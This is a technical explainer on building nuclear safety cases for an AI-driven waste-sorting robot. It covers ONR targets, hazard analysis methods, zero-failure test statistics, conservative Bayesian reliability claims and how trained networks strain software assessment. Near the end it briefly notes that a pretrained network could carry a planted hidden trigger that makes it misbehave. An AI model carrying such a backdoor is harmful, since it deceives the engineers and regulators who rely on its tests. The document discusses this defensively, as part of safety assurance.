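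| Release of material that people could breathe in | 20–350 mSv, or 18,800 mSv if the containment explodes | None |
| Criticality, an accidental nuclear chain reaction | 11,300,000 mSv | About 100 mSv |

A person controlled AWE's arm throughout, but the figures would be the same if a neural network moved it. Keeping people out of the room removes every dose in the table except the one from criticality, which it reduces by a factor of about 100,000. Wallwork and Ross therefore made an unoccupied process area the main safety function. They treated the robot's stops, force sensors and speed limits as defence in depth, meaning extra layers of protection behind the main one.

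Nuclear engineers already set causes aside in some parts of their work. In severe accident analysis, they design measures for a small number of damaged states because many different sequences lead to the same ones. For some internal and external hazards to which engineers cannot attach a useful frequency, the draft SAPs also allow them to choose a suitably severe event, called a "surrogate maximum credible event", and design for that. A licensee that wanted to treat a network's errors in the same way would have to justify extending the idea to them.

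Regulators and industry reached a similar answer when they worked through an imaginary safety case for a robotic glovebox. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list the ways each part or function can fail and trace the effects. According to ONR and the Environment Agency's *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)*, a note from an early workshop mentioned the problem of applying FMEA to machine learning and suggested that hardware might deal with it. At a later workshop, participants decided that the key change for autonomous operation was to replace the glovebox with containment that could withstand any force anyone could postulate the arm exerting in a fault.

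### What the approach depends on

Working back from the harm requires a closed setting, in which the engineers know what the arm can reach and how hard it can push. A shielded cell comes close to this, but an existing glovebox may not, depending on how the robot gets in. *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes building a new glovebox with the robot inside, or inserting the robot into an existing one through a port meant for an operator's arm. An inserted robot is often covered by a sleeve that keeps contamination off it and helps maintain the containment. Because the sleeve is part of the barrier, the arm could cause a leak by tearing it, even without hitting anything.

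The approach also requires a complete list of harms. This is more realistic than listing every error, but a robot can add harms that were not a concern when people did the work. Participants in the glovebox exercise wondered whether an arm might be strong enough to change the form of the nuclear material, or might introduce a moderator, which slows neutrons and can make a chain reaction easier to sustain. Either could lead to a criticality. ONR and the Environment Agency reported that each way of using an AI system needs its own hazard analysis. The list for an arm that a person steers may therefore be wrong for the same arm working alone.

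A list of only dangerous movements would also miss harms from the robot doing too little, such as stopping with a leaking item in its gripper.

However, engineers who assume that the arm will do anything its motors allow may specify heavier barriers than its real behaviour warrants, and the licensee could spend a lot of money protecting against movements the arm never makes. ONR wants design basis analysis to be conservative without being "overly pessimistic".

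### Comparing the methods

Structured methods help a team find harms and dangerous actions that it would otherwise overlook. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a technique from the 1960s, the team applies guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to each part of a process. SHARD, a version for computer-based systems, uses five guide words: omission, commission, early, late and value. By applying them to the command "open the gripper", a team can identify that the gripper might stay shut, open without a command, open before the item is set down, open too late, or open by the wrong amount. The team doesn't need to know how the controller works to do this, which is especially useful when the controller is a neural network. But applying "value" to the vision model shows only that the model might assign the wrong class, not which items it will misclassify.

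Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, begins with the losses the team wants to avoid. The analysts draw the system as a set of controllers, the things they control and the feedback between them. They then look for commands that would be unsafe if given, withheld, mistimed or continued for too long. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) contrasts this with FMEA and notes that STPA does not focus on reliability or likelihood. That suits a network whose error rate is unknown. The method can also reveal accidents in which every component works as its designers intended. In the sorting cell, an operator might see the arm pause, assume it had finished, and reach for a rejected item by remote control just as the arm started again.

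In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) applied SHARD and STPA to MammoBot, a prototype with two arms that supports patients with reduced upper-body strength during breast X-rays. The analyses produced eight new safety requirements: three from SHARD alone, three from STPA alone and two from both. For example, only SHARD led to a minimum waiting period after any change of posture, and only STPA led to a requirement to show whether the system or the radiographer is responsible for moving to the next stage. This suggests that a team using only one of the methods would have missed something, which is hard to reconcile with the claim in the *STPA Primer* that the causes identified with STPA are a superset of those identified with other techniques. However, the comparison is small and based on a model of the procedure, not on clinical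 use, and nobody knows how many hazards both methods missed.

Ordinary STPA may also be too coarse for a learned component. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compared it with DeepSTPA, a new version that also covers the development process and the network's finer functions. Ordinary STPA identified only some of the hazards. DeepSTPA identified more but took longer and was more complex. Because the same paper introduced DeepSTPA, an independent trial would be useful. HAZOP is easier to carry out and explain, according to *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022).

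The US nuclear industry faced a similar problem with conventional digital controls. Clark (2019), of Sandia National Laboratories, reports that research sponsored by the Electric Power Research Institute found no single method adequate for the complexity of digital hazards. Sandia therefore combined ideas from STPA with fault trees. For a small sorting cell, a licensee could reasonably use SHARD on the task steps and STPA on the handovers between the arm and the operator.

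The University of York's method for autonomous systems, SACE, concentrates on the robot's decisions. In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) tell analysts to divide each task into steps and mark the points where the robot needs information about its surroundings and the points where it must choose what to do. For each choice, they tabulate the real state of the surroundings, the state the robot has registered, the options and the outcomes. In one example, a mobile robot can respond to an object in its path by carrying on, slowing down, changing course or stopping. If it has not detected the object and carries on, it collides. Stopping may also be hazardous, because the robot could become an obstruction.

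Each hazardous scenario carried into the safety case combines what the robot is doing, the real state of its surroundings, and its decision. Hawkins and colleagues leave out what the robot has registered, because they regard an error there as only a hypothetical cause. For the sorting robot, one scenario is that the arm is carrying a valve, the set-down point is already occupied, and the robot decides to lower the valve. This scenario covers the hazard whether the cause is a dirty lens, an out-of-date image or a misreading by the network, so nobody has to think of all three.

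SACE is easiest to apply when the robot has a few distinct options. The sorting robot's grip point could be almost anywhere in the image, so the analysts would have to group the possibilities ("on a loose item", "on the lid of a can") and might leave out a group. Hawkins and colleagues accept that there may be situations nobody anticipates, and suggest independent review and simulation to find gaps in the analysis.

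Burroughes, Marsland and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics*, applied SACE to the initial design of a robotic glovebox with AI that would help prepare and process nuclear material. They supplied the resulting safety case as an example for the glovebox exercise. Two of the six authors, Matt Osborne and Richard Hawkins, also helped write SACE. The study therefore supports the claim that a team can use SACE on a nuclear robot more strongly than the claim that SACE finds more hazards than HAZOP or STPA.

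York researchers used different methods in a later glovebox project. *Assuring AI in nuclear decommissioning* (Imrie and Stefanakos, 2025) describes a laboratory arm controlled by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from a reward. The team combined SHARD with functional failure analysis, a study of how each function could fail and how serious the result would be. The resulting requirements included preserving the glovebox's integrity and classifying objects correctly. Engineers can turn the integrity requirement into limits on force and reach, but correct classification depends on the learned component. The team also assumed that objects would be disentangled before the arm handled them. Objects in a tray of mixed waste may still be tangled, and an arm that lifts a cable could drag something else with it.

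### Five rows of the sorting robot's fault schedule

For the sorting robot, the engineers can enter the dangerous event itself as the initiating event and list the known causes beside it. If the network could also cause the event, they add "unknown cause". The figures below are invented, and the doses assume that no safety measure works.

| Initiating event | Cause | Frequency | Dose without protection | Safety measures |
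|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm or its load strikes a sealed can | Controller fault, operator error, *unknown cause* | Assumed frequent | 30 mSv to an operator, from escaped dust | Barrier between the arm and the cans |
| Item falls onto a sealed can | Worn gripper, *unknown cause* | Assumed frequent | 30 mSv to an operator, from escaped dust | Strong cover over the cans |
| Load strikes the cell window | Controller fault, operator error, *unknown cause* | Assumed frequent | 25 mSv to an operator, from lost shielding | Steel stops set back to allow for the longest item |
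| Battery goes into the container for the press | *Unknown cause* | Up to 10 a year | 40 mSv to a press operator, from a fire | Separate check before pressing |
| Power fails during a lift and the arm sags onto a can | Supply or cable fault | Once in 2 years, from site records | 30 mSv to an operator, from escaped dust | Brakes that close without power |

The schedule would also need the remaining frequency of harm and the overall protection claim, which depend on how reliable the safety measures are.

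Engineers can write "unknown cause" only in the column for causes. They still have to give a definite figure for the dose and show that each measure works against the arm's full speed and force. A falling item needs the entry too, even though it looks like a purely mechanical fault, because a badly chosen grip point can let the item slip. Only the power failure doesn't need it, because the network doesn't control the power supply.

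There are no records for estimating how often an unknown cause will occur, so the cautious choice is to assume that the event is frequent. For frequent events, anything above 20 mSv on site needs design basis analysis. A vendor might argue that the network would drive the arm into a can only once in 5,000 years, which would raise the threshold to 200 mSv and exclude that cause from the analysis. That exclusion would depend entirely on a reliability figure for the network, and the engineers should not accept one for this purpose without very good evidence.

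If the barrier holds against the arm's full force from every direction, the row for the arm striking a can remains valid even when somebody discovers a new way for the network to misread a photograph. A way round the barrier would invalidate it, so reviewers would do better to look for gaps in the barrier than to collect more examples of misread waste.

Limits on speed, force or reach will not stop the arm from putting a battery into the container for the press, because it makes the same gentle movement with a battery as with a glove. The cell walls will not contain the harm either, because the container leaves the cell for the press. At the 5% error rate assumed earlier, as many as ten batteries a year could go to the press, or a hundred if batteries rise to one item in ten. Without a separate check before pressing, the licensee would be relying on the network to prevent a fire.

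## Setting numerical targets and testing against them

The fault schedule still needs a figure for how often each accident would happen with the safety measures in place, and the licensee can compare that figure with the numerical targets ONR publishes. The figure is hard to produce for a trained network because engineers can't calculate it from the failure rates of parts. They have to watch the robot work and count its mistakes, and the number of picks they must watch grows quickly as the target gets stricter.

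### ONR's targets

The current SAPs contain nine numerical targets, and ONR sets each at two levels. A new facility should at least meet the basic safety level (BSL). The basic safety objective (BSO) is stricter and reflects modern standards. These are some of the targets:

| What the target limits | BSL | BSO |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly dose in normal work to an employee who works with radiation | 20 mSv (legal limit) | 1 mSv |
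| Yearly dose in normal operation to anyone off the site | 1 mSv (legal limit) | 0.02 mSv |
| One person's risk of death from accidents at the site | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |
| Any single accident giving someone on site 20–200 mSv | Once in 100 years | Once in 10,000 years |
| Any single accident giving someone on site 200–2,000 mSv | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 100,000 years |
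| Accidents that kill 100 or more people, at once or eventually | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |

Apart from the two legal limits, these numbers are guidance for inspectors and do not bind licensees. When the risk is below the BSO, inspectors need not ask for further safety improvements and can limit themselves to checking the arguments, but the licensee's ALARP duty applies at every level of risk.

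In the draft new SAPs, ONR keeps the accident figures but calls the targets "risk indicators" and renames the BSO the "regulatory focus level". It adds that nobody should treat that level as a target or objective. This mostly changes the emphasis, since the old BSO already marked the point at which inspectors should stop spending their time.

### From the site to one pick

An engineer can't tell from a target for a whole site how safe one robot has to be, so licensees often set quotas. They give each facility a share of the site's permitted risk, then divide that share among the facility's possible accidents. In one possible accident, the sorting robot's arm strikes a sealed can and an operator receives 30 mSv. ONR equates 1 mSv with a risk of death of about 1 in 20,000, so 30 mSv corresponds to a risk of death of about 0.0015. The quotas below are invented, and the calculation assumes that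 the same operator is always at the window.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Site BSL for one person's risk of death from accidents | 10^-4 a year |
| The cell's share: one tenth | 10^-5 a year |
| Share of that for can strikes: 30% | 3 × 10^-6 a year |
| Permitted frequency of the release: divide by 0.0015 | 0.002 a year, or once in 500 years |
| Permitted chance per pick: divide by 20,000 picks | 1 in 10 million |
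| The same, behind a barrier that fails once in 1,000 strikes | 1 in 10,000 |

A frequency of once in 500 years falls between the BSL and the BSO for a single accident of this size. The last two rows, which matter most to the designer, show that adding a barrier raises the maximum allowed rate of hazardous movements from one in 10 million picks to one in 10,000, provided the barrier works as well against the network's errors as against other faults.

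A licensee could adjust the quotas to fit its test results. If testing supported only 1 in 8,000, it could raise the share for can strikes from 30% to 38% and appear to comply. ONR warns inspectors not to be drawn into arguments of this kind, because adjusting an estimate slightly so that it meets a target doesn't make an unsafe plant safe. It tells them to treat the targets as approximate and to take a pessimistic view of any case that only just meets one.

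### Counting clean trials

Probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the chance that a protective system fails when it has to act. It suits an emergency shutdown system, which acts only when something else goes wrong. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) recommends a failure rate over time for equipment that actively controls a process, as the sorting robot does. But the robot works in separate picks, so engineers can treat each pick as a demand and each hazardous movement as a failure.

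Suppose every pick has the same chance *p* of a hazardous movement, and the picks are independent. The chance of *n* clean picks in a row is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run that long would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. The exact formula gives these numbers:

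| Claim, at 95% confidence | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| Fails at most 1 time in 10 (90% detection) | 29 |
| At most 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| At most 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| At most 1 in 10 million | About 30 million |

The number of failure-free demands needed to support a target probability of failure on demand (pfd) is about 3 divided by the pfd for 95% confidence, and about 4.6 divided by the pfd for 99%. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives 4,602 failure-free demands for a pfd of 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence.

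The separate check for batteries before pressing shows how a small trial can mislead. A detector that finds 29 different batteries out of 29 has demonstrated 90% detection. If the network sends ten batteries a year towards the press, a detector that misses one in ten lets one through every year. The BSL for a 40 mSv accident allows one in 100 years, so if every crushed battery starts a fire, the detector may miss only one battery in 1,000. Demonstrating that miss rate takes about 3,000 batteries, and the site's waste contains 200 a year.

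For the arm, 30,000 clean picks would support the figure of 1 in 10,000. At the normal rate of 20,000 picks a year, they would take 18 months. Even then, the result would be compatible with up to two hazardous movements a year (20,000 × 0.0001). The true number might be zero, but the test couldn't show that. Without the barrier, the licensee would need 30 million clean picks, which would take 1,500 years at the same rate.

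The licensee could save time by building a mock-up with harmless waste. At one pick a minute, day and night, the robot would finish 30,000 in three weeks. The arithmetic would be the same, but three assumptions would become harder to defend:

- The test items must resemble the real ones and turn up in the same proportions. Few people will fill a mock-up with thirty-year-old waste of unknown history.
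- The trials must be independent. Rearranging the same 300 objects on the tray 30,000 times reveals a lot about positions and much less about objects.
- Somebody must notice every failure. If the checkers catch only half of the hazardous movements, 30,000 apparently clean picks support 1 in 5,000 and not 1 in 10,000.

The trial can continue after a single failure, but it must be longer. With one failure, the 95% bound rises from 3/*n* to about 4.74/*n*, so the licensee needs about 47,400 picks in total. Many engineers would rather fix the fault and start a new count, but this is often less strict than keeping the failure on the record. If the failure came on pick 1,000, a new count would need another 30,000 clean picks, while keeping the failure would need about 46,400 more picks. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites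 a similar 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright, that it is more conservative to count the failure and assume that the repair changed nothing.

### What testing cannot reach

Littlewood and Strigini considered much stricter requirements, such as civil aviation's requirement of fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failures per hour. They showed that an observer who starts with no opinion and sees a program run for a time *t* without failing should give it only an even chance of running for another *t* without failing. The observer would have to watch a program run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to give it an even chance of running safely for another billion. By the same reasoning, a sorting robot that has made 30,000 clean picks has an even chance of making the next 30,000 cleanly.

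Finding and fixing faults helps less and less as a program improves. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the program's estimated mean time to failure was 289 time units, and testing had taken 22 times that long. By the 130th failure, the mean had risen to 1,054 units, but testing had taken 70 times that long. Faults that cause frequent failures are found early, and those that remain rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

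Butler and Finelli, whom Bishop and colleagues also cite, reached a similar conclusion in a 1993 paper on life-critical software. They considered testing a program only from outside, and modelling its internal structure to try to work out the reliability of the whole. They argued that both approaches would require more testing than anybody could carry out.

These arguments count strongly against a robot with a target of 1 in 10 million, but much less against one with a target of 1 in 10,000. Three weeks of testing in a mock-up is an ordinary engineering expense. However, even 1 in 10,000 is not easy to justify. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported that figure for the software that shuts down the Sizewell B reactor. The cheapest way for the licensee to stay within what testing can show is to set a less demanding target for the network, which is why the barrier in the quota calculation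 is so valuable.

### Starting from a stated belief

Clean trials are rarely the only evidence, because the engineers also know who built the robot, how carefully, and how earlier versions behaved. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with test results. But it normally requires an expert to state a complete prior distribution, meaning how strongly they believe in every possible value of the pfd before the test, and hardly anyone can do this honestly.

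Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. In the version that Bishop and colleagues published in 2011, the expert makes one statement: "I am 1 − *x* sure that the pfd is below *y*." Many distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the worst of them. Before any testing, the worst case puts all the belief in the claim at exactly *y*, and all the doubt at a pfd of 1, where the system fails every time. The expected pfd is then

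(1 − *x*)*y* + *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy*

If an expert is 95% sure that the robot makes fewer than one hazardous movement in 10,000 picks, *x* is 0.05 and *y* is 0.0001. The formula gives 0.0501, or about 5%, which would be a thousand hazardous movements a year. Nobody expects so many, but the expert's statement alone doesn't justify a lower figure, because the expert hasn't said how often the robot would make hazardous movements if the claim were false. At the same level of confidence, reducing *y* to one in a million would still give about 5%.

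Bishop and colleagues worked out the worst case for experts with different degrees of belief that the probability of failure on demand was below 0.0005. The worst case improves greatly once the system has handled some demands successfully, because even one success rules out a system that always fails.

| Clean demands | 90% sure | 95% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1005 | 0.0505 | 0.0105 |
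| 50 | 0.00128 | 0.00088 | 0.00057 |
| 1,000 | 0.00054 | 0.00052 | 0.00050 |

For the sorting robot, the same formula brings the 5% down to 0.03% after 100 clean picks and 0.012% after 1,000. Most of the apparent saving over 30,000 picks comes from the expert's belief, since the test results alone support a bound of only 0.3% after 1,000 clean picks. The licensee therefore has to justify the 95%, and a good record with earlier products is weaker support than it seems. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, somebody with no earlier opinion should put the chance of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A vendor would need 18 successful robots, all built in the same way for similar work, to reach 95%.

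The bound also never falls below *y*, however long the robot works without trouble. Bishop and colleagues can remove this floor if the expert accepts that the system may have no faults at all. An expert who gives that an even chance, and is 95% sure of a pfd below 0.0005, can claim 0.00019 after 1,000 demands without a failure. It is reasonable to believe that a system may have no faults if it is a simple trip with a few inputs and a proof that its logic is right, but not if it is a network that misreads one battery in twenty.

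More recent work has extended the method without greatly reducing the testing it requires. In one example in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, 10^-4 is one of the limits in the expert's stated beliefs, and the worst case requires between 46,861 and 51,882 failure-free demands, depending on the other assumptions. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) covers software that can fail by false alarm or by miss, and derives bounds for assessors who don't know which occurred. A sorting cell could easily have this problem, because an operator who sees a glove in the wrong container may not know what the network took it for.

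### Doubt about the claim itself

The 95% in the zero-failure rule describes the test. If the robot's true failure rate were 1 in 10,000 or worse, it would get through 30,000 picks without a failure at most 5% of the time. The 95% in the expert's statement is instead a degree of belief, and it should account for everything that might make the claim wrong, including a badly designed test.

Mixing them up gives wrong answers in either direction. If an engineer put the test's 95% and 1 in 10,000 into the formula *x* + *y* − *xy*, the result would be 5%, yet a robot that failed in 5% of its picks would have no realistic chance of making 30,000 without a failure. If every value of *p* is treated as equally likely before the test, the expected failure rate after such a run is about 1 in 30,000. The formula applies when the doubt is about something the test could not have revealed. Suppose the experts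 see a 5% chance that the lighting in the mock-up was so unlike the real cell's that the trial was worthless. Another 30,000 picks in the mock-up would not change that 5%, but a hundred in the real cell would start to reduce it.

People are not very good at allowing for such doubt. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, asked 12 experts to judge a safety function in a published case study. Three doubted it so much that they gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that its pfd was 0.01 or better, but the average implied by their full answers was 0.01, at the edge of the band. The value they thought most likely was comfortably below 0.01, but the possibility of much higher values raised the average. The paper also records a proposal by a study group on computers in the UK nuclear industry to add a second principle alongside ALARP, called ACARP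 ("as confident as reasonably practicable"). Nobody had adopted it by 2011.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2025), in *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable*, apply this thinking to the moment when a regulator lets a new system start work. Regulators have accepted very strong safety claims that later turned out to be false, with the Boeing 737 MAX as a recent example. So in early operation, the risk a reasonable person should assume depends mainly on how often such claims are wrong, and hardly at all on the number in the claim. In a talk on the same research, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) gave a hypothetical example in which 90% of newly certified airliner types had an accident rate of 10^-7 per flight and 10% had a rate of 10^-2. A passenger on a new type would then face a risk of about 1 in 1,000 per flight.

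The worst-case estimate improves slowly as the system runs without accidents. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024), an assessor who is 80% sure of a probability of failure on demand of 10^-5 needs 1,000 accident-free demands before the worst-case estimate falls to 10^-4. This is a reason to introduce new systems gradually. Rushby's *Indefeasible Assurance* describes this process for aircraft. Only a few planes fly in the first six months, so the manufacturer initially needs confidence in relatively few flights. Those flights then support confidence in the next, larger set.

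A modest second claim can lower the expected rate of hazardous movements in the early period more than a bolder first claim can. Suppose the licensee could show that, even if the figure of 1 in 10,000 is wrong, conventional limits in the motion software keep hazardous movements below 1 in 100. The expected rate would be 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 0.0006, which is 12 hazardous movements a year instead of a thousand. Engineers often already have the evidence for such a fallback but leave it out because it seems unnecessary beside the main claim. Adelard's route map for ONR cites both the 2007 and 2025 papers and recommends research into how doubt affects an ALARP argument for learned components.

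### Why learned components strain the method

The zero-failure rule does not depend on how the robot works, so it applies to a relay, a person or a neural network. That makes it attractive for a network nobody fully understands, but it also means the result depends entirely on the trials being a fair sample of the real work.

Suppose the network fails only on loose cables, where one pick in 100 sends the arm into a can. In the mock-up, one item in 1,000 is a loose cable, so the overall failure rate is 1 in 100,000, and the robot has about a 74% chance of completing 30,000 picks without a failure. The site then starts dismantling an old control room, and one item in ten is now a loose cable. The failure rate becomes 1 in 1,000, or 20 hazardous movements a year, which is ten times the rate the test appeared to rule out. Littlewood and Strigini had already warned that a reliability figure applies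 to a program in one environment, and that nobody knew how to convert it for another. Under a general rule in ONR's SAPs that fits this case, the licensee should identify the limits within which its data apply and should not extrapolate beyond them without justification.

Engineers can avoid this with a steel beam by testing it under a heavier load than it will carry in use. A beam that carries two tonnes will carry one, so a single severe test covers a range of gentler conditions. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this generally doesn't work for software, because its output does not change smoothly with its input. Given a network's cliff edges, a robot that copes with a tray of tangled, dirty scrap in poor light may still misread one clean valve. Random sampling still works as long as the waste stays the same, since it picks up odd failures in proportion to how often they occur. But the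 engineers can't replace 30,000 ordinary picks with 300 difficult ones, and they can't assume the robot will handle new waste safely just because it looks similar to the old.

Retraining is the most awkward problem in practice. After a small repair to conventional software, an engineer can examine the changed lines and argue that the rest behaves as before. Littlewood and Strigini are wary even of that argument, since there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program. Retraining can change any of a network's answers, so the old picks are no longer a sample of its behaviour and the count must restart from zero. If the vendor supplied a new version every six months, each would complete only 10,000 picks before the next arrived. The best bound would be 3 in 10,000, or six hazardous movements a year.

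A pass is also weaker evidence when a vendor has made repeated attempts. A network whose true failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 picks without a failure. If a vendor put 14 such versions through separate trials, the chance that at least one would pass is about 51%, and the vendor could submit that version with a perfect record. A licensee should therefore ask for the results of every trial, including those of failed versions. It should also keep the test items away from the developers, because a network trained on them will do better in the trial than in the cell.

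## Assuring the software and the learned component

Even 30,000 picks without an error support only a modest claim about the network, so the licensee will want other evidence that it can be trusted. For conventional software, engineers examine how the program was written and the program itself. British regulators learned to weigh such evidence alongside test results around 1990, when the designers of a power station proposed using a computer to shut down its reactor.

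### The computers at Sizewell B

Sizewell B is a pressurised water reactor that started up in 1995. Its computer-based primary protection system reads the plant's sensors and shuts the reactor down if it detects a fault. The system runs roughly 100,000 lines of code, and nobody could have tested every combination of sensor readings and stored values in a program of that size.

The project first sought a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 10,000 for this system, but experts could not agree on that figure, so the project accepted 1 in 1,000 in the safety case. The weaker claim cut the number of failure-free tests needed for 99% confidence from about 46,000 to about 4,600. Independent analysts used a mathematical tool called MALPAS to compare the code with its specification, and others checked that the compiled program in the machines matched the source code. Engineers also tested the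 system with simulated reactor faults.

The reactor needed far better protection than 1 in 1,000, and a second, simpler system supplied the rest. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the guide for inspectors also known as TAG 046, gives the arithmetic. The two systems together could fail at most once in 10 million demands, which typically meant 1 in 1,000 for the primary system and 1 in 10,000 for the secondary:

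10^-3 × 10^-4 = 10^-7

Multiplying the figures is valid only if the two systems do not tend to fail on the same demands. The argument at Sizewell B relied on the secondary system being simple hardware. ONR still treats it as an open question whether anyone can show that two complex computer systems fail independently. Where one computer system is not enough, ONR normally expects the second system to be simple hardware, as at Sizewell B.

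Nuclear regulators have dealt before with plant whose responses nobody could check in full. Sizewell B's software was deterministic, but nobody could list all its behaviour, and the regulator accepted it with a lower reliability claim and a simpler system alongside it. The precedent is weaker for a neural network, because the analysts at Sizewell B had a specification and could compare the code with it.

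### ONR's two-part test

For software that matters to safety, ONR asks for two bodies of evidence, which it calls legs. One leg, *production excellence*, is evidence that the developers did good work at every step, from the first specification to the commissioned system. They should follow accepted standards, work under a modern quality management system and test every function. People who did not write the specification or the design should check the finished system against the specification before it goes to the site.

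*Independent confidence-building measures* begin once the developers have finished. A team independent of the supplier examines the final product, preferably using different methods from the supplier's, and reviews the development process and the tests. If this team finds many faults, the licensee must have them corrected, look back through the production process for similar mistakes elsewhere, and then repeat enough of the independent checks to restore confidence.

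Each leg makes up for a weakness in the other. Careful developers can still produce a bad program, and inspecting the finished program can reveal this. Inspectors will overlook some faults, but there are fewer to overlook if the developers were careful. ONR may expect less of one leg where the other is strong, though it wants both to be sound.

The amount of evidence depends on the system's safety class. These are ONR's indicative figures, with examples of the code analysis it would expect:

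| Class | Claim ONR initially accepts | Best claim with stronger evidence | Code analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | As for class 2, plus boundary values, formal inspections and run-time errors |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | Design review, plus the flow of control and data |
| 3 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | Design review |

The figures are failures per demand for a system that acts only when called on, and dangerous failures per year for one that runs continuously. ONR wants the case to rest mainly on deterministic evidence, such as code analysis, supported by statistical tests.

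The sorting robot runs continuously, so the yearly figures apply. Without a barrier between the arm and the cans, the invented quotas would allow one release in 500 years, or 0.002 a year. That is a class 2 claim, stricter than ONR would initially accept. With the barrier in place, the network is allowed one hazardous movement in 10,000 picks, or two a year. ONR expects the two-part test for claims better than about 0.3 a year, so a licensee that claims no better than two a year would not need it. The licensee would still have to justify the network under ALARP, but could do so with much less evidence.

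The barrier does not protect against batteries. The detector that checks the waste before pressing must miss no more than one battery in 1,000, which is the best claim ONR allows for a class 2 system. If the detector were a second neural network, it would have to pass the two-part test at a demanding level. The licensee could not reach the figure by combining weak networks. Two networks that each miss one battery in 20 cannot be assumed to miss only one in 400 together, because they may well miss the same ones. When one fault sequence involves several low-integrity control systems, ONR wants the combined chance of failure claimed for them to be no better than about 1 in 10.

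### Applying the test to a trained network

Adelard expects learned components to be assessed against the same two legs as other software, but finds problems with both. In the robot, these problems concern the network. Much of the robot's software is conventional, including the camera drivers, the table that links classes to containers and the program that moves the arm, and the usual evidence is available for all of it.

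| Evidence | Supporting code | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Development standards | Long established | New and unsettled |
| Tracing of requirements | Down to lines of code | Only as far as the training data |
| Configuration control | Applies | Applies, and must cover data and training |
| Records of data | Seldom important | Essential |
| Static analysis | Can find faults in the logic | Can show that the network runs without crashing |
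| Independent tests | Can concentrate on boundary values | Have to sample the real work |

Standards bodies have published several documents on machine learning in the past few years. Adelard doubts that they settle what good practice is, because machine learning developers work by experiment and their methods change quickly. Even a mature standard would help less with machine learning than with ordinary software. Conventional developers work in phases, and in each phase they look for mistakes made in the previous one, for example by comparing a design with its specification. A reviewer cannot compare a learned component's several million weights with the requirement to find batteries.

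A requirement for a network also has to be written differently. "The robot shall identify batteries" is useless as a test because every network will sometimes fail it. Adelard recommends stating the range of inputs and the acceptable level of performance. For the sorting robot, the requirement might be to identify at least 95% of batteries longer than 30 mm, under the cell's own lighting, in waste from the named building. Engineers can test that, but they cannot derive requirements for the training images and the algorithm and then show that, together, these guarantee the 95%.

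Configuration control applies to a neural network almost unchanged. The licensee needs a record of the exact version of everything that went into the robot, which for a network includes the training and test images, the algorithm, the training settings and the final weights. Even the order of the training images can noticeably change the result. With a digital fingerprint of the weights file, an inspector can confirm that the network in the cell is the one that passed the tests.

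For a learned component, records of the data serve much of the purpose that a specification serves for conventional software. Adelard proposes that the licensee show that its data are relevant to the job, trustworthy, and sufficient in quantity and coverage. Photographs from the cell are the most relevant, but the licensee may have few of them. Public collections hold millions of images, but these may look nothing like contaminated scrap, and the quality of simulated images depends on how accurately the cell is modelled. A mistake in the data can also be hard to notice. If the developers photographed every battery on a blue tray, the network might learn to recognise the tray, and a test set taken from the same photographs would not expose the error.

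Adelard suggests including extra examples of rare, dangerous items in the training data. That makes sense for batteries, which are only one item in a hundred. But ONR wants statistical tests to follow the frequencies of real operation, so the licensee should not measure the overall error rate on a set with the same surplus of batteries. It needs to collect the training and test data separately, or correct the error rate for the surplus.

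Many vendors take a network that another company trained and adapt it with their own images. They may have no record of the original training data, and someone could have planted a hidden trigger that makes the network misbehave. Adelard still thinks this approach may satisfy ALARP in many low-hazard uses, where the better performance outweighs the doubt about the network's origins. For a battery detector at the edge of class 2, missing records would be a serious gap in production excellence.

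The independent team can also check less. It can use static analysis, which examines code without running it, to prove that the program containing the network will never divide by zero or overrun its memory. This matters because a software crash in mid-lift is itself a hazard. But the usual measures of test coverage no longer show how thorough the testing was. ONR expects tests to run every line of code at least once, and one photograph runs nearly every line of a simple image classifier, because the program performs the same multiplications whatever the picture shows.

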